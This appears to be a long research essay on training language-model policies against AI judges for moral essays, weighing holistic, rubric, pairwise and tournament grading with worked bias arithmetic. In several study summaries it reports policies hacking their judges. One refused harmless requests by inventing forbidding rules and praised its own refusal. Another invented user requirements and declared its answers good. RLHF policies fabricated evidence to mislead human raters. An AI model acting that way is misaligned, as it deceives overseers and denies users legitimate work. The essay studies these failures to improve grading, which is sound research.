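If q, b and e are independent and each has a variance of 1, the expected gain in true quality is 2.51 × (1 − c) ÷ √3. On average, the chosen essay is 0.72 better than a random draft when c is 0.5 and 0.72 worse when c is 1.5.

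Averaging judges does not help if they all like confidence to the same degree. It removes e and leaves b alone.

| Who picks the best of 100 | Gain when c = 0.5 | Gain when c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | +0.72 | −0.72 |
| Average of four judges with the same bias | +0.84 | −0.84 |
| Average of unlimited judges with the same bias | +0.89 | −0.89 |

When the bias does more harm than good, a bigger panel makes the outcome worse because it is better at finding the most confident essay. The panel's members would also look more trustworthy than unbiased judges, because their shared liking for confidence counts as agreement. The scores of two judges who share the bias correlate at 0.67, compared with 0.50 for the two unbiased judges in the first version of the model.

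Random disagreement between judges is easy to reduce by averaging their scores. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six configurations of two language models grade exam answers and calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between answers. On the same twelve questions, reliability was 0.88 when the judges had the full rubric and 0.63 when they had neither criteria nor an official answer. If the judges' errors were independent, averaging the scores of six judges who each had a reliability of 0.63 would raise reliability to about 0.91, by the standard formula for averages.

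Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer changed almost nothing. This is a bad sign for moral rubrics, which have no official answer to rely on. Lin did not test the criteria without the official answer on those questions.

### Does noise protect a judge?

Noise reduces the damage only by weakening the search, and it reduces the benefits of a good judge in the same proportion. If the judge who likes confidence had seven times as much error variance, the loss at c = 1.5 would shrink from 0.72 to 0.42. The developer could get almost the same result by keeping the original judge and choosing among eight drafts instead of 100.

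Reinforcement learning weakens even this protection. A policy in training learns from many thousands of scored drafts. Over that many scores, the grader's random errors largely cancel out, but a steady preference for confident essays remains.

In the model so far, more drafts always push quality in the same direction, whereas real policies often improve for a while and then get worse. The model reproduces that pattern if we assume that some confidence is good for an essay and that quality falls with the square of the distance from the ideal amount, so that true quality = q − b²/2. The judge's score is still q + b + e.

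| Drafts | Winner's average score | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.06 | +0.62 |
| 100 | 4.34 | +0.54 |
| 1,000 | 5.61 | +0.27 |
| 10,000 | 6.67 | −0.10 |

A light search finds essays that are better and only slightly too confident. In a heavier search, the excess confidence keeps growing, and the harm from it grows faster than the benefit from higher q. The score never reflects this harm. So a developer who tried a holistic judge on 16 drafts and liked the results would have learned little about how it would perform in training.

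### Training against a single score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on general user requests. Their judges gave each response one score from 0 to 9, under broad instructions about following the request, being accurate and helpful, and avoiding harm. The researchers first fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores of a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, then used those models as judges to train the policies.

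Some of the training judges gave a score without writing out any reasoning. They came in four sizes, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and policies exploited all of them. Most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then collapsed. With larger training judges, the reference scores generally peaked higher and collapsed later. A penalty for drifting from the original policy did not prevent the collapse.

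The researchers then gave the judge a rubric, which gpt-oss-120b wrote separately for each request. They measured agreement with the reference judge on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. The rubrics raised agreement from 41.73 to 60.90 for a 14-billion-parameter judge without fine-tuning, and from 87.82 to 89.72 for the fine-tuned version. But policies trained against the fine-tuned judge with rubrics still hacked it. Written criteria can therefore make a holistic judge more accurate on ordinary texts without making it safe to optimize against. The judge gave an overall score with the rubric in view, so the experiment didn't test separate verdicts on each criterion.

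Other judges reasoned in writing before giving a score. Here the results depended on how the judge had learned to reason.

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | What happened to policies trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Hacked the judge |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Hacked the judge |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 85.99 | Hacked the judge |
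| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.94 | High scores from the reference judge |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.34 | High scores from the reference judge |

Agreement on fixed texts barely predicted which judges would fail. Two judges with nearly identical agreement, 85.99 and 85.94, led to opposite results, and the judge with the highest agreement of all failed.

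### When the reference judge is fooled too

The high scores in the last two rows are misleading evidence for holistic judgment, because the policies earned them through deception. Their scores from the reference judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. The researchers inspected more than 100 responses from a Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge, and all of them used the same deception. The policy refused a harmless request, invented a rule that forbade it, and praised its own refusal as correct. The reference judge gave these responses high marks even though they did nothing the user had asked for.

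The judge's instructions already warned about manipulative responses, because the researchers had seen some in early trials. The researchers then added warnings about this specific trick, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it.

In the model's terms, the training judge and the reference judge shared a bias, probably because one had learned to reason by imitating the other. The usual test of a grader did not detect this because the training and reference scores rose together. Mahmoud and colleagues had warned that their panel might share blind spots with the training judge, and this case is an example of that problem.

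The deception also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative writing portion of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The policy did much worse on the benchmark's harder technical prompts (39%), and policies built on the two Qwen models did less well on the benchmark. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share more weaknesses than two unrelated models would. They also date from 2025, and a current frontier model might detect an invented rule. Training a policy against that model would then favor any deception it failed to detect.

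Liu and colleagues suggest using several judges or several prompts but did not test this. The arithmetic above implies that this helps only to the extent that the judges or prompts have different biases. If each of four judges favored a different irrelevant trait, averaging their scores would cut each trait's influence to a quarter.

A moral essay would need a subtler version of the trick, and we can only guess whether a policy would find one. The essay on eating animals might state that the question properly concerns only suffering, dismiss the value of the hen's lost future as off topic, and then claim credit for answering every relevant objection. A judge who accepted that framing would have no objections left to check. Cooper and colleagues guard against part of this by giving raters the position under attack as a separate text, so that a critique can't quietly redefine it.

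### Rewarding a model for arguing well

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model on moral arguments, hoping that rewarding it for arguing well would also make it judge well. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic solver to check that, as formally stated, no action could fulfil both conflicting duties. The model argued each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. It wrote eight answers at a time, then judged them itself by comparing them in pairs. Its reasoning as judge covered 15 aspects of argument quality, but the training score came only from its overall preference.

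The researchers compared 101 features of language and layout in the policy's answers from its first and second passes through the dilemmas. Words of obligation such as "must" and "should" increased by about one standard deviation, or about a quarter of a standard deviation after adjusting for the answers' greater length. These words were the most strongly associated with the training score of all the features that changed consistently. "Because" and "even if" became rarer and "thus" more common, as the answers shifted from giving reasons for a claim and admitting exceptions to it toward deriving a verdict.

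This happened under all five theories, so the judge was probably favoring a way of talking rather than one moral doctrine. Such language doesn't necessarily make an argument worse, since an argument about duty has to use "must" somewhere, and the policy also used more words of possibility, such as "may". No human rated the policy's arguments, so the experiment can't show whether they improved.

The policy's moral judgment mostly did not improve. On a benchmark that asks for the moral of a fable, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. On requests for personal advice, the policy became much more direct, but it accepted the user's framing of the situation more often (7.5% of posts, up from 5.2%). Its tendency to side with whoever was telling the story hardly changed. Its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas did change less often when the researchers reversed the order of the options, but this consistency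 came from learning to commit to an answer and doesn't necessarily mean better judgment.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained each version of the policy only once, at the same small size and with the policy as its own judge. Two variants, one trained on invented dilemmas and one whose hidden reasoning was also trained, showed the same split between consistency and accuracy, so the result is less likely to be a fluke. A judge that doesn't share the policy's weights might reward a different style.

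The judge was also biased toward longer answers. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted a penalty from each answer's score based on how much longer it was than the average of its group of eight. This removed the advantage of length within each group, but the average answer still grew from 780 words to 1,078. The penalty could not prevent this because it stays the same if all eight answers grow by, say, 100 words. Any correction that compares drafts only with one another has the same limitation. For example, a penalty for sounding more confident than the other drafts would not stop them all from becoming more confident together.

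The researchers had checked the judge against human ratings of 15,000 pairs of short arguments. When the judge gave a consistent verdict, it agreed with people's preference 78.5% of the time. Its overall preference followed rhetoric more closely than logic on those human-written arguments, but followed logic more closely on the policy's answers. Checking a judge on human-written arguments therefore doesn't reliably show what it will respond to in a policy's answers.

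### People as judges

A policy can also learn to fool human readers who give overall verdicts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a reward model to predict people's verdicts and then trains a policy to score well with that model. In two of the paper's three setups, a policy answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the third, it wrote a program, and the training score was a simple stand-in for the quick tests that human reviewers tend to run. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

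| Setup | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The policies hardly became more accurate in any of the three setups. The evaluators reported that the trained policy argued more coherently for wrong answers. It invented more convincing evidence, quoted selectively, and replaced obvious fallacies with subtle ones. Untrained policies sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which readers easily noticed.

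These results, which researchers often cited as evidence of what ordinary RLHF does, are weaker evidence than they seemed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500 before passing them to the policy. By GPT-4o's estimate, this made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models received none of the story text, so they could reward an answer only for sounding right.

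Chandna and colleagues reran the setup with the general reward model. They switched to a newer policy that could take in a whole story, let it reason first, and gave the reward model the story too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, although its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The absence of a fall is hard to interpret because accuracy started near the 50% expected from guessing and had little room to drop.

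They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two setups. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators are often rushed. The original figures still fairly record what those readers accepted, but they aren't a good estimate of how much a normal training run would mislead people.

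Grading moral arguments may be closer to the faulty setup than to the repaired one. No text a developer could give the judge would settle whether a painless death wrongs a hen in the way that a story settles questions about its plot. The judge can still check an essay's sources, whether it describes the opposing view accurately, and whether its conclusion follows. The rerun suggests that giving the judge the material it needs for such checks can matter a great deal, because the policy can then gain from getting these things right.

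### What sways readers besides merit

More recent studies have looked at which features change people's overall verdicts on moral advice and persuasive text. None of them trained a policy, but an optimizer could exploit each feature if the training score reflected the same preference.

The cleanest result, on authorship, comes from *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), which used dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, an advice column in the *New York Times*. Participants chose the more useful of two replies, one by the columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and one by GPT-4 in a similar style. They chose GPT-4's reply 53.7% of the time when they didn't know who had written which, and about 47% of the time when they did, so the label alone changed the result by about seven points. A developer can fix this bias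 by hiding the label, but can't hide a confident tone in the same way.

Readers guess who wrote a text even when it isn't labelled. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), participants read short justifications for choices in moral dilemmas, guessed whether a person or a model from the GPT-3.5 family had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. Overall, they agreed less with justifications they believed came from a machine, whoever had written them. Length, typing errors and the use of "I" affected their guesses but were not directly associated with agreement.

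If people's guesses about whether a machine wrote a justification affect how they rate it, a policy could raise its ratings by making typing errors. But people may instead guess that a justification came from a machine because they dislike it. The study can't fully separate these explanations, because participants made both judgments about the same text. The effect also disappeared for the newer of the two models in dilemmas that involve directly harming someone.

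Agreeing with the reader also raises ratings. In two experiments, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated the quality of replies about 9% higher when the replies affirmed what they already believed. A moral essay that flattered its grader's convictions would probably get a similar boost in ratings. Having several people with opposing views rate each essay should weaken this bias, because their biases would favor different essays.

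The best evidence on confident language comes from quiz questions, where the truth is known. For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paired quiz takers with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for persuading them. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers went along with Claude 45.7% of the time and with the human 35.4% of the time. When the persuader argued for the right answer, the gap was only 3.5 percentage points.

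The researchers then looked for features of the text that might explain Claude's advantage. When they analyzed five features together, only the frequency of extreme words such as "completely" and "totally" helped to explain it. Length did not help once the other features were included, and hedging made no detectable difference. The analysis was exploratory and counted words without regard to context, so extreme words may stand in for something else about Claude's style. Following advice in a quiz also differs from rating an argument highly. Still, the result fits what happened when Gemma judged its own moral arguments, and it resembles the suspicion that an untrained judge gave top marks to worthless critiques because their prose was fluent and confident.

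Claude's advantage shrank by about one point with each further question, and the decline came from cases where it argued for the wrong answer. People who had stayed sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow its advice afterwards. Human persuaders had no such decline. A language model that scores drafts in training normally has no memory of earlier drafts, so it can't become suspicious after reading a confident essay that turned out to have little substance.

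## Comparing two arguments instead of scoring one

A teacher who can't decide whether an essay deserves 7 or 8 out of 10 may still be sure that it is better than another essay. In pairwise grading, the judge reads two texts and says only which is better, instead of scoring each text by itself as in pointwise grading. According to *Who can we trust?* (2026), language models' comparisons tend to be more stable than their scores and closer to human judgment. Switching to pairwise grading changes which weaknesses a policy can exploit, but it doesn't settle the dispute between rubrics and holistic judgment, because a judge can compare two essays as wholes or criterion by criterion.

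### From verdicts to rankings and rewards

A judge's choice can depend on which text comes first. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judging ordinary debates picked the correct side 75% of the time when it spoke first and 32% of the time when it spoke second. Language models have position biases too, so researchers usually ask the judge twice, with the texts in both orders, and average the answers. If F(A, B) is the probability that the judge prefers A when A comes first, then

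p(A beats B) = [F(A, B) + 1 − F(B, A)] ÷ 2.

Suppose the judge gives A a 0.8 probability of being the better essay when A comes first, and a 0.4 probability when B comes first. The judge favors whichever essay comes first, but A's average probability is 0.6, so A still ranks ahead.

To turn many verdicts into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, which gives each text a strength θ and assumes that

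P(A beats B) = θ_A ÷ (θ_A + θ_B).

Suppose we add Essay C, which states its conclusion and little else, to Essays A and B on eating animals, and 30 judges compare each pair. A beats B 20 times, B beats C 20 times, and A beats C 24 times. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce these results exactly, since 4/(4+2) and 2/(2+1) both equal 20/30, and 4/(4+1) equals 24/30. Strengths of 400, 200 and 100 fit equally well because the model determines only the ratios between strengths.

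As *IRPM* (2026) notes, developers commonly use this model to train a reward model that scores single texts. The comparisons then shape the grader, but the policy trains against ordinary pointwise scores. To use comparisons directly, a developer can reward each draft with its win rate against the other drafts in its group:

reward = number of wins ÷ (G − 1), where G is the number of drafts.

With eight drafts there are 28 pairs, and a draft that beats five of the other seven earns a reward of 0.71. The average reward is always 0.5 because every comparison has one winner and one loser, and *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that no policy can raise it. Training still makes the winners more likely, but since the average stays flat, a developer learns nothing by comparing the training curve with a reference judge's and needs a fixed opponent to measure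 progress.

### Why the evidence on fixed texts conflicts

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found that comparing texts was safer than scoring them one at a time. They used a small model as a stand-in for the judge to search for a short phrase that would raise the grade of any text it followed, then tried the phrase on larger judges. It could earn top marks for any text when those judges gave individual scores, but had much less effect when they compared texts in pairs. The judges were early chat models, and a current one may well ignore such a phrase.

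Two later studies found that comparison makes judges more vulnerable to superficial features. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested judges on 319 misleading pairs, where one response follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. They also used 1,131 human judgments of ordinary pairs. The table shows how often the judge agreed with people.

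| Judge | Misleading pairs, pointwise | Misleading pairs, pairwise | Ordinary pairs, pointwise | Ordinary pairs, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Comparing two arguments helped on ordinary pairs but hurt on misleading ones. The benefit may be overstated here, because the ordinary pairs allowed ties and whole-number scores produce many of them. On another benchmark, which had no ties, GPT-4o did about 4 points better by comparing than by scoring. The harm on misleading pairs fell from 16 points for the weakest judge to 2 for the strongest, so a current model might show little of it on this test. But training would keep pushing a policy to produce pairs that mislead that model.

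Jeong and colleagues also read 100 explanations behind wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the worse response's flaw but chose that response anyway. One benchmark prompt asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. A judge preferred a list of uses in medicine, finance and elsewhere to a description of a robot vacuum cleaner because the list was broader. When the same judge assessed each response separately before choosing, it noted that the prompt asked for one example. A judge of moral essays could similarly prefer a long list of considerations to one well-developed argument.

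Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which response in each pair a judge preferred, then had a model rewrite the loser to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing the content. Across four open-weight judge models, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two responses and 9% when it scored them separately. Some flips may be justified, since a rewrite by a newer model can improve a text in other ways.

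Their second test avoids that problem by using prompts with three formatting instructions that a program can check, so the researchers knew when two responses followed the instructions equally well. Judges who scored each response separately gave equal marks to 85–93% of these matched pairs. Judges who compared the two responses called a tie in only 2–7%, although the prompt allowed ties. The researchers then paired an assertive response that broke some instructions with a plain one that followed them all. Judges comparing the responses lost the most accuracy when the assertive one had broken only one or two of the three instructions, while the accuracy of judges scoring separately hardly changed.

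These results are compatible with those of Raina and colleagues. Let q be a text's quality and b the credit that a judge gives for its style. In a comparison, A wins if

(q_A − q_B) + (b_A − b_B) > 0.

When the two texts are equally good, even a slight difference in style decides the comparison, whereas a judge who gives whole-number scores will usually round away a style advantage of 0.2. The added phrase exploits a different weakness, probably by pushing the judge toward the top score whatever the text says. In a comparison, the answer that favors the text containing the phrase is "first" when that text is shown first and "second" when it is shown second, so a push toward either answer cancels out when the researcher averages the two orders.

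Rounding gives less protection in training than in these tests. In their pointwise experiments, Liu and colleagues used the judge's probability-weighted average score because it separates drafts more finely. Two drafts can then score 6.9 and 6.8, and GRPO enlarges the difference.

### Pairwise judges in training

This enlargement is one reason some developers have moved to comparisons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pointwise scores that spanned about a quarter of the available range within each group of answers. In *Pref-GRPO*, a paper on training image generators, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) blame the enlarged differences for pictures that turned unnaturally dark as their scores rose. Rewarding win rates instead of scores substantially reduced the problem.

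Win rates are robust to small biases only when real differences in quality decide the comparisons. Suppose four drafts of a moral essay are equally good and differ only in how confident they sound. A judge who always picks the more confident draft produces win rates of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which GRPO converts to advantages of about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. A pointwise judge who gives all four drafts a 7 produces no training signal, which is correct here because the drafts are equally good.

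*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on long research reports, using the same policy, rubrics and judge for both. It tested the win rate over all pairs and also repeated knockout tournaments, in which a draft earns a point for each round it survives. The untrained policy scored 32.1 out of 100.

| Training score | After 600 steps | After 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|
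| One overall rating | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Separate criterion scores, combined | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Separate criterion scores, each normalized first | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Best tournament | 52.3 | 55.1 |

The policy learned faster from comparisons, but one pointwise method caught up with the plain win rate by step 1,100. The tournament figures are the best of ten settings, each run only once, and the leader at step 600 later fell to 47.8. The same model served as the training judge and graded the finished policies, so the scores can't show whether the policies learned to exploit it.

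Liu and colleagues tested this with a separate reference judge. They trained two 8-billion-parameter judges to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's choices between two responses. The judge that answered immediately agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90.0% of test pairs, and the judge that reasoned first agreed on 94.8%. They then used each judge to train a small Llama policy on each response's win rate within its group, and tracked progress by comparing the policy's responses with GPT-4o's.

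The policy trained against the non-reasoning judge hacked it severely, while the one trained against the reasoning judge also did well with the reference judge and with GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard. The second policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder technical prompts, almost level with OpenAI's much stronger o3 model (92.4% and 86.8%).

This policy had learned to deceive, like the one in the pointwise experiments. It added invented requirements to the user's request, wrote a response that met them, and repeatedly declared that the response was good. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the extra requirements as the user's own, which counted against the other response. This deception is especially effective in comparisons because making the other response look worse helps a policy as much as making its own look better.

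The policy from the pointwise experiments had done much worse on the harder prompts. The pairwise experiment is good evidence that comparison alone does not prevent reward hacking, although the researchers tried only one policy because pairwise training took about six times as long. It doesn't prove that comparison is easier to exploit than pointwise scoring, because the pointwise judge was half the size and Arena-Hard itself compares responses in pairs.

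A moral essay could use a respectable-looking version of this trick. It might open with the claim that any serious treatment of eating animals must discuss farm inspections, and then discuss them. Essay A, which supports the central premise but never mentions inspections, would look incomplete beside it, although a judge scoring Essay A alone would have no reason to expect them.

### Which moral essays to compare

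Suppose one essay argues that eating animals that lived well is permissible and another argues that it is wrong. A judge who thinks it is wrong may prefer the second essay just because of its conclusion. *BiasScope* (2026) lists a related "fallacy-oversight bias", in which a judge looks only at whether the conclusion is correct and misses faults such as equivocation.

MoReBench's rubrics gave similar average scores to essays on opposite sides, but comparisons can magnify a small bias. Suppose a judge favors one conclusion by as much as it would favor an essay half a standard deviation better in quality. If quality is normally distributed and unrelated to the conclusion, the favored side wins 64% of comparisons. Among drafts from a single policy, quality may vary only a fifth as much, and with the same bias the favored side then wins 96%. A policy free to choose its conclusion would probably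 soon defend only the favored one.

The obvious remedy is to specify the conclusion in the prompt, so that every draft in a group defends the same one. The judge's opinion of that conclusion then applies equally to both drafts in a comparison, and the verdict depends more on the reasoning. Cooper and colleagues similarly rank critiques only against other critiques of the same position.

When two essays argue for the same conclusion, a judge can still favor the one whose moral premises it shares. If one essay defends eating animals by appealing to total well-being and another by arguing that a creature without plans has less to lose, a utilitarian judge may favor the first. A policy trained on such comparisons also learns to argue for whatever conclusion the prompt assigns, so its success is no evidence that it can tell which conclusion is right. If developers want to train that ability too,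 they have to compare essays on opposite sides at some point.

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) describes a useful check for whether a judge favors one side. For questions without a consensus, the study replaced full responses with bare stances, such as "Yes" and "No". If a judge consistently prefers one bare stance, a developer should expect the same preference to influence comparisons of full essays.

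### Cycles, and winners that are still bad

Comparisons can contradict one another. Suppose three essays for the same conclusion have different strengths.

| | Support for premises | Replies to objections | Illustrative cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay D | best | worst | middle |
| Essay E | middle | best | worst |
| Essay F | worst | middle | best |

A judge who prefers whichever essay is better in most respects will choose D over E, E over F, and F over D. Each essay wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same win-rate reward and the group provides no training signal. The Bradley–Terry model also gives all three the same strength. It therefore predicts a 50% chance of either essay winning in every pair, even though the judge always picks the same one.

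To save comparisons, some methods compare every draft with a single draft from the group, called the anchor. When the results form a cycle, such as D beating E, E beating F, and F beating D, the rewards depend on which draft is the anchor. E loses if the anchor is D but wins if it is F.

Judges that score each text separately can't produce such cycles, as *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes, because numbers can always be ranked. But giving a single score means assuming how much, say, good support counts relative to good replies. Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common scale measures them both, and if the merits of arguments are like that, a cycle may accurately reflect how the arguments compare.

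In practice, many cycles are probably mistakes. On general requests, Tripathi and colleagues found inconsistent triples in 10.8% of samples with an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 7.6% with a 70-billion-parameter one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* likewise reports fewer cycles with a stronger judge. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that rewording the judge's instructions helped little. Cycles may well be more common for moral essays, whose merits are harder to weigh against each other than those of most everyday responses.

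Even a perfectly consistent ranking doesn't show that the top-ranked essay is good. If all eight drafts equivocate on "harm", one of them still wins the most comparisons and earns the highest reward. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their tournament study that relative rewards don't identify factual errors or flaws in reasoning, and they rely on outside tests to measure progress.

Comparing each draft with a fixed text of known quality is a partial remedy. Beam's developers compare each answer with an anchor answer under a rubric of nine attributes, and subtract a penalty for length because their judge preferred longer answers. Their internal comparisons predicted that the finished model would beat a competitor 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred it 56.3% of the time. An earlier version of the training recipe had collapsed when the policy exploited its reward model, so the anchor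 and rubric may not fully explain the later success. For a moral essay, the anchor could be an expert's essay for the same conclusion. The anchor would become less useful as the policy improved, because once every draft beats it, the comparison no longer shows which drafts are better.

### Comparing essays criterion by criterion

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines comparison with scoring on separate criteria. Its judge first lists the important differences between two texts, then follows a fixed general guide to write weighted criteria that suit those differences. For each criterion it gives a verdict from −2 (the first text is much worse) to +2 (much better). The final score is the weighted average of the verdicts.

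When comparing Essays A and B, the judge would skip the conclusion and definitions, which both essays provide. It might give A +2 for supporting the central premise (weight 3), −1 for handling objections (weight 3) and −1 for illustrative cases (weight 1). A's score would be (6 − 3 − 1) ÷ 7, or about +0.29, so A wins, although B was ahead on the yes-or-no checklist. The order changes because the judge can treat B's reply about inspections as a modest advantage, whereas it earned full credit on the checklist. If the judge had given A −2 for objections, B would have won. As with any weighted sum, a policy could still make up for an unsupported premise with small advantages elsewhere.

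With the same judge and guide, the judge's verdicts matched the benchmarks' labels 89.4% of the time on average when it compared texts and 86.1% when it scored them separately. Writing the criteria without seeing the two texts removed most of this gain on the two benchmarks where the researchers tried it. Jia and colleagues also trained a large policy with each method, using a randomly chosen draft from each group as the anchor. Its average across five public benchmarks was 71.3 with comparisons, 69.4 with separate rubric scores and 68.4 with a conventional reward model. More than half of the 1.9-point gain of comparisons over separate rubric scores came from one benchmark, and they trained only one policy with each method. They did not track a reference judge's scores during training, so the results provide little evidence about reward hacking.

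They report that the policy trained on comparisons took clearer stances and hedged less than the one trained with a conventional reward model, and they count this as progress. It may be, but Tripathi and colleagues found that assertiveness sways judges especially in comparisons, so the policy may just have learned to sound sure. The difference matters a lot for moral essays because an honest essay sometimes has to admit that its central premise is doubtful.

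Criteria drawn from the differences between two texts may also be easy to steer, though nobody seems to have tested this. If one essay discusses inspections and the other doesn't, the judge may write a criterion about inspections, much as GPT-4.1 adopted the invented requirements.

Jeong and colleagues propose a simpler hybrid, in which the judge analyzes each text separately and then compares them using both analyses. On the misleading pairs, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 36% to 54% and GPT-4o-mini's from 68% to 78%, though it barely helped GPT-4o. On ordinary pairs, it lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points. A judge of moral essays could write out each essay's premises and weakest step before seeing the other essay, so that one essay's claims about what is essential could not affect the analysis of the other. The judge would still see both essays in the final comparison,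 and none of the training experiments described here used this method.

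## Rotating or hiding the criteria

A fixed list of criteria gives a policy the same targets at every step, so a developer could keep changing the list. The developer can draw a random subset from a fixed pool at each training step, which leaves the target roughly the same on average. A model can also write new criteria, or rewrite old ones, as the policy's behavior changes, which moves the target. Finally, the developer can keep some criteria out of training and use them only to check the result, so that they have no effect on the policy.

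### Why people hedge when they can't predict the reward

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this problem in jobs with several parts that compete for a worker's time. Paying more for one part draws effort away from the others, which economists call the effort-substitution problem. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract in such cases. In general, the harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the rewards should be for whatever competes with it. A rubric that gives many points for illustrative cases could therefore do harm if judges are bad at telling whether a premise has support, even though illustrative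 cases are good in themselves.

An old remedy for gaming is to keep people uncertain about what will be graded. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces it to Jeremy Bentham, who wanted civil service candidates not to know which parts of a subject the examiners would test. The paper's modern examples of gaming include responses to the *U.S. News* ranking of American law schools, a weighted sum with published weights. Some schools cut their full-time places to raise their students' median test score, and some created jobs for their own graduates.

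Ederer and colleagues model a worker with two tasks, one of which costs him more effort. Only he knows which. The employer commits to a coin toss that decides which task will pay more, and the worker has to divide his effort before he learns the result. Suppose that only the winning task pays, at a rate of 1 per unit of effort, and that the harder task costs 20% more per unit. Their formulas then give these efforts:

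| Worker's aversion to risk | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cares only about average pay) | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

A risk-averse worker spreads his effort across tasks to insure against low pay, because an extra dollar matters more to him when he would otherwise earn little. If his risk aversion is below about 0.4, he puts no effort into the harder task.

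The insurance costs money, because the employer must pay a risk-averse worker more to accept a gamble. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open contract does better unless three conditions hold. The worker must be risk-averse enough to work on both tasks. He must know something the employer doesn't about which task is easier, since otherwise the employer could pay more for the harder one. And the tasks must complement each other strongly enough that the employer needs balanced effort. Even then, uncertainty is worthwhile only in some cases, such as when the difference in difficulty is small.

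Ederer and colleagues wrote about people, so applying their model to a language model is an inference. Two of the conditions plausibly hold for moral essays. Developers seldom know in advance which criteria will be easy for a policy to imitate, and support for a premise is worth more in an essay that also answers the main objection to it. Risk aversion is doubtful, because a student sits an exam once and fears an unlucky draw of criteria, whereas a policy in training receives scores on many thousands of drafts, and the usual methods push it toward a high average. The policy is therefore more like the worker in the first row of the table, for whom the coin toss changes nothing.

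### Random draws and the average score

A short calculation supports this. Let mₖ be 1 if a training step keeps criterion k and 0 if it drops it, and suppose that each criterion has a probability f of being dropped. With the weights wₖ and verdicts sₖ from before, the expected weighted sum is

E[Σ mₖwₖsₖ] = (1 − f) × Σ wₖsₖ.

The factor 1 − f is the same for every text, so the essay with the highest expected score under random draws also has the highest score on the full rubric. A policy that maximizes expected reward therefore has the same target as before.

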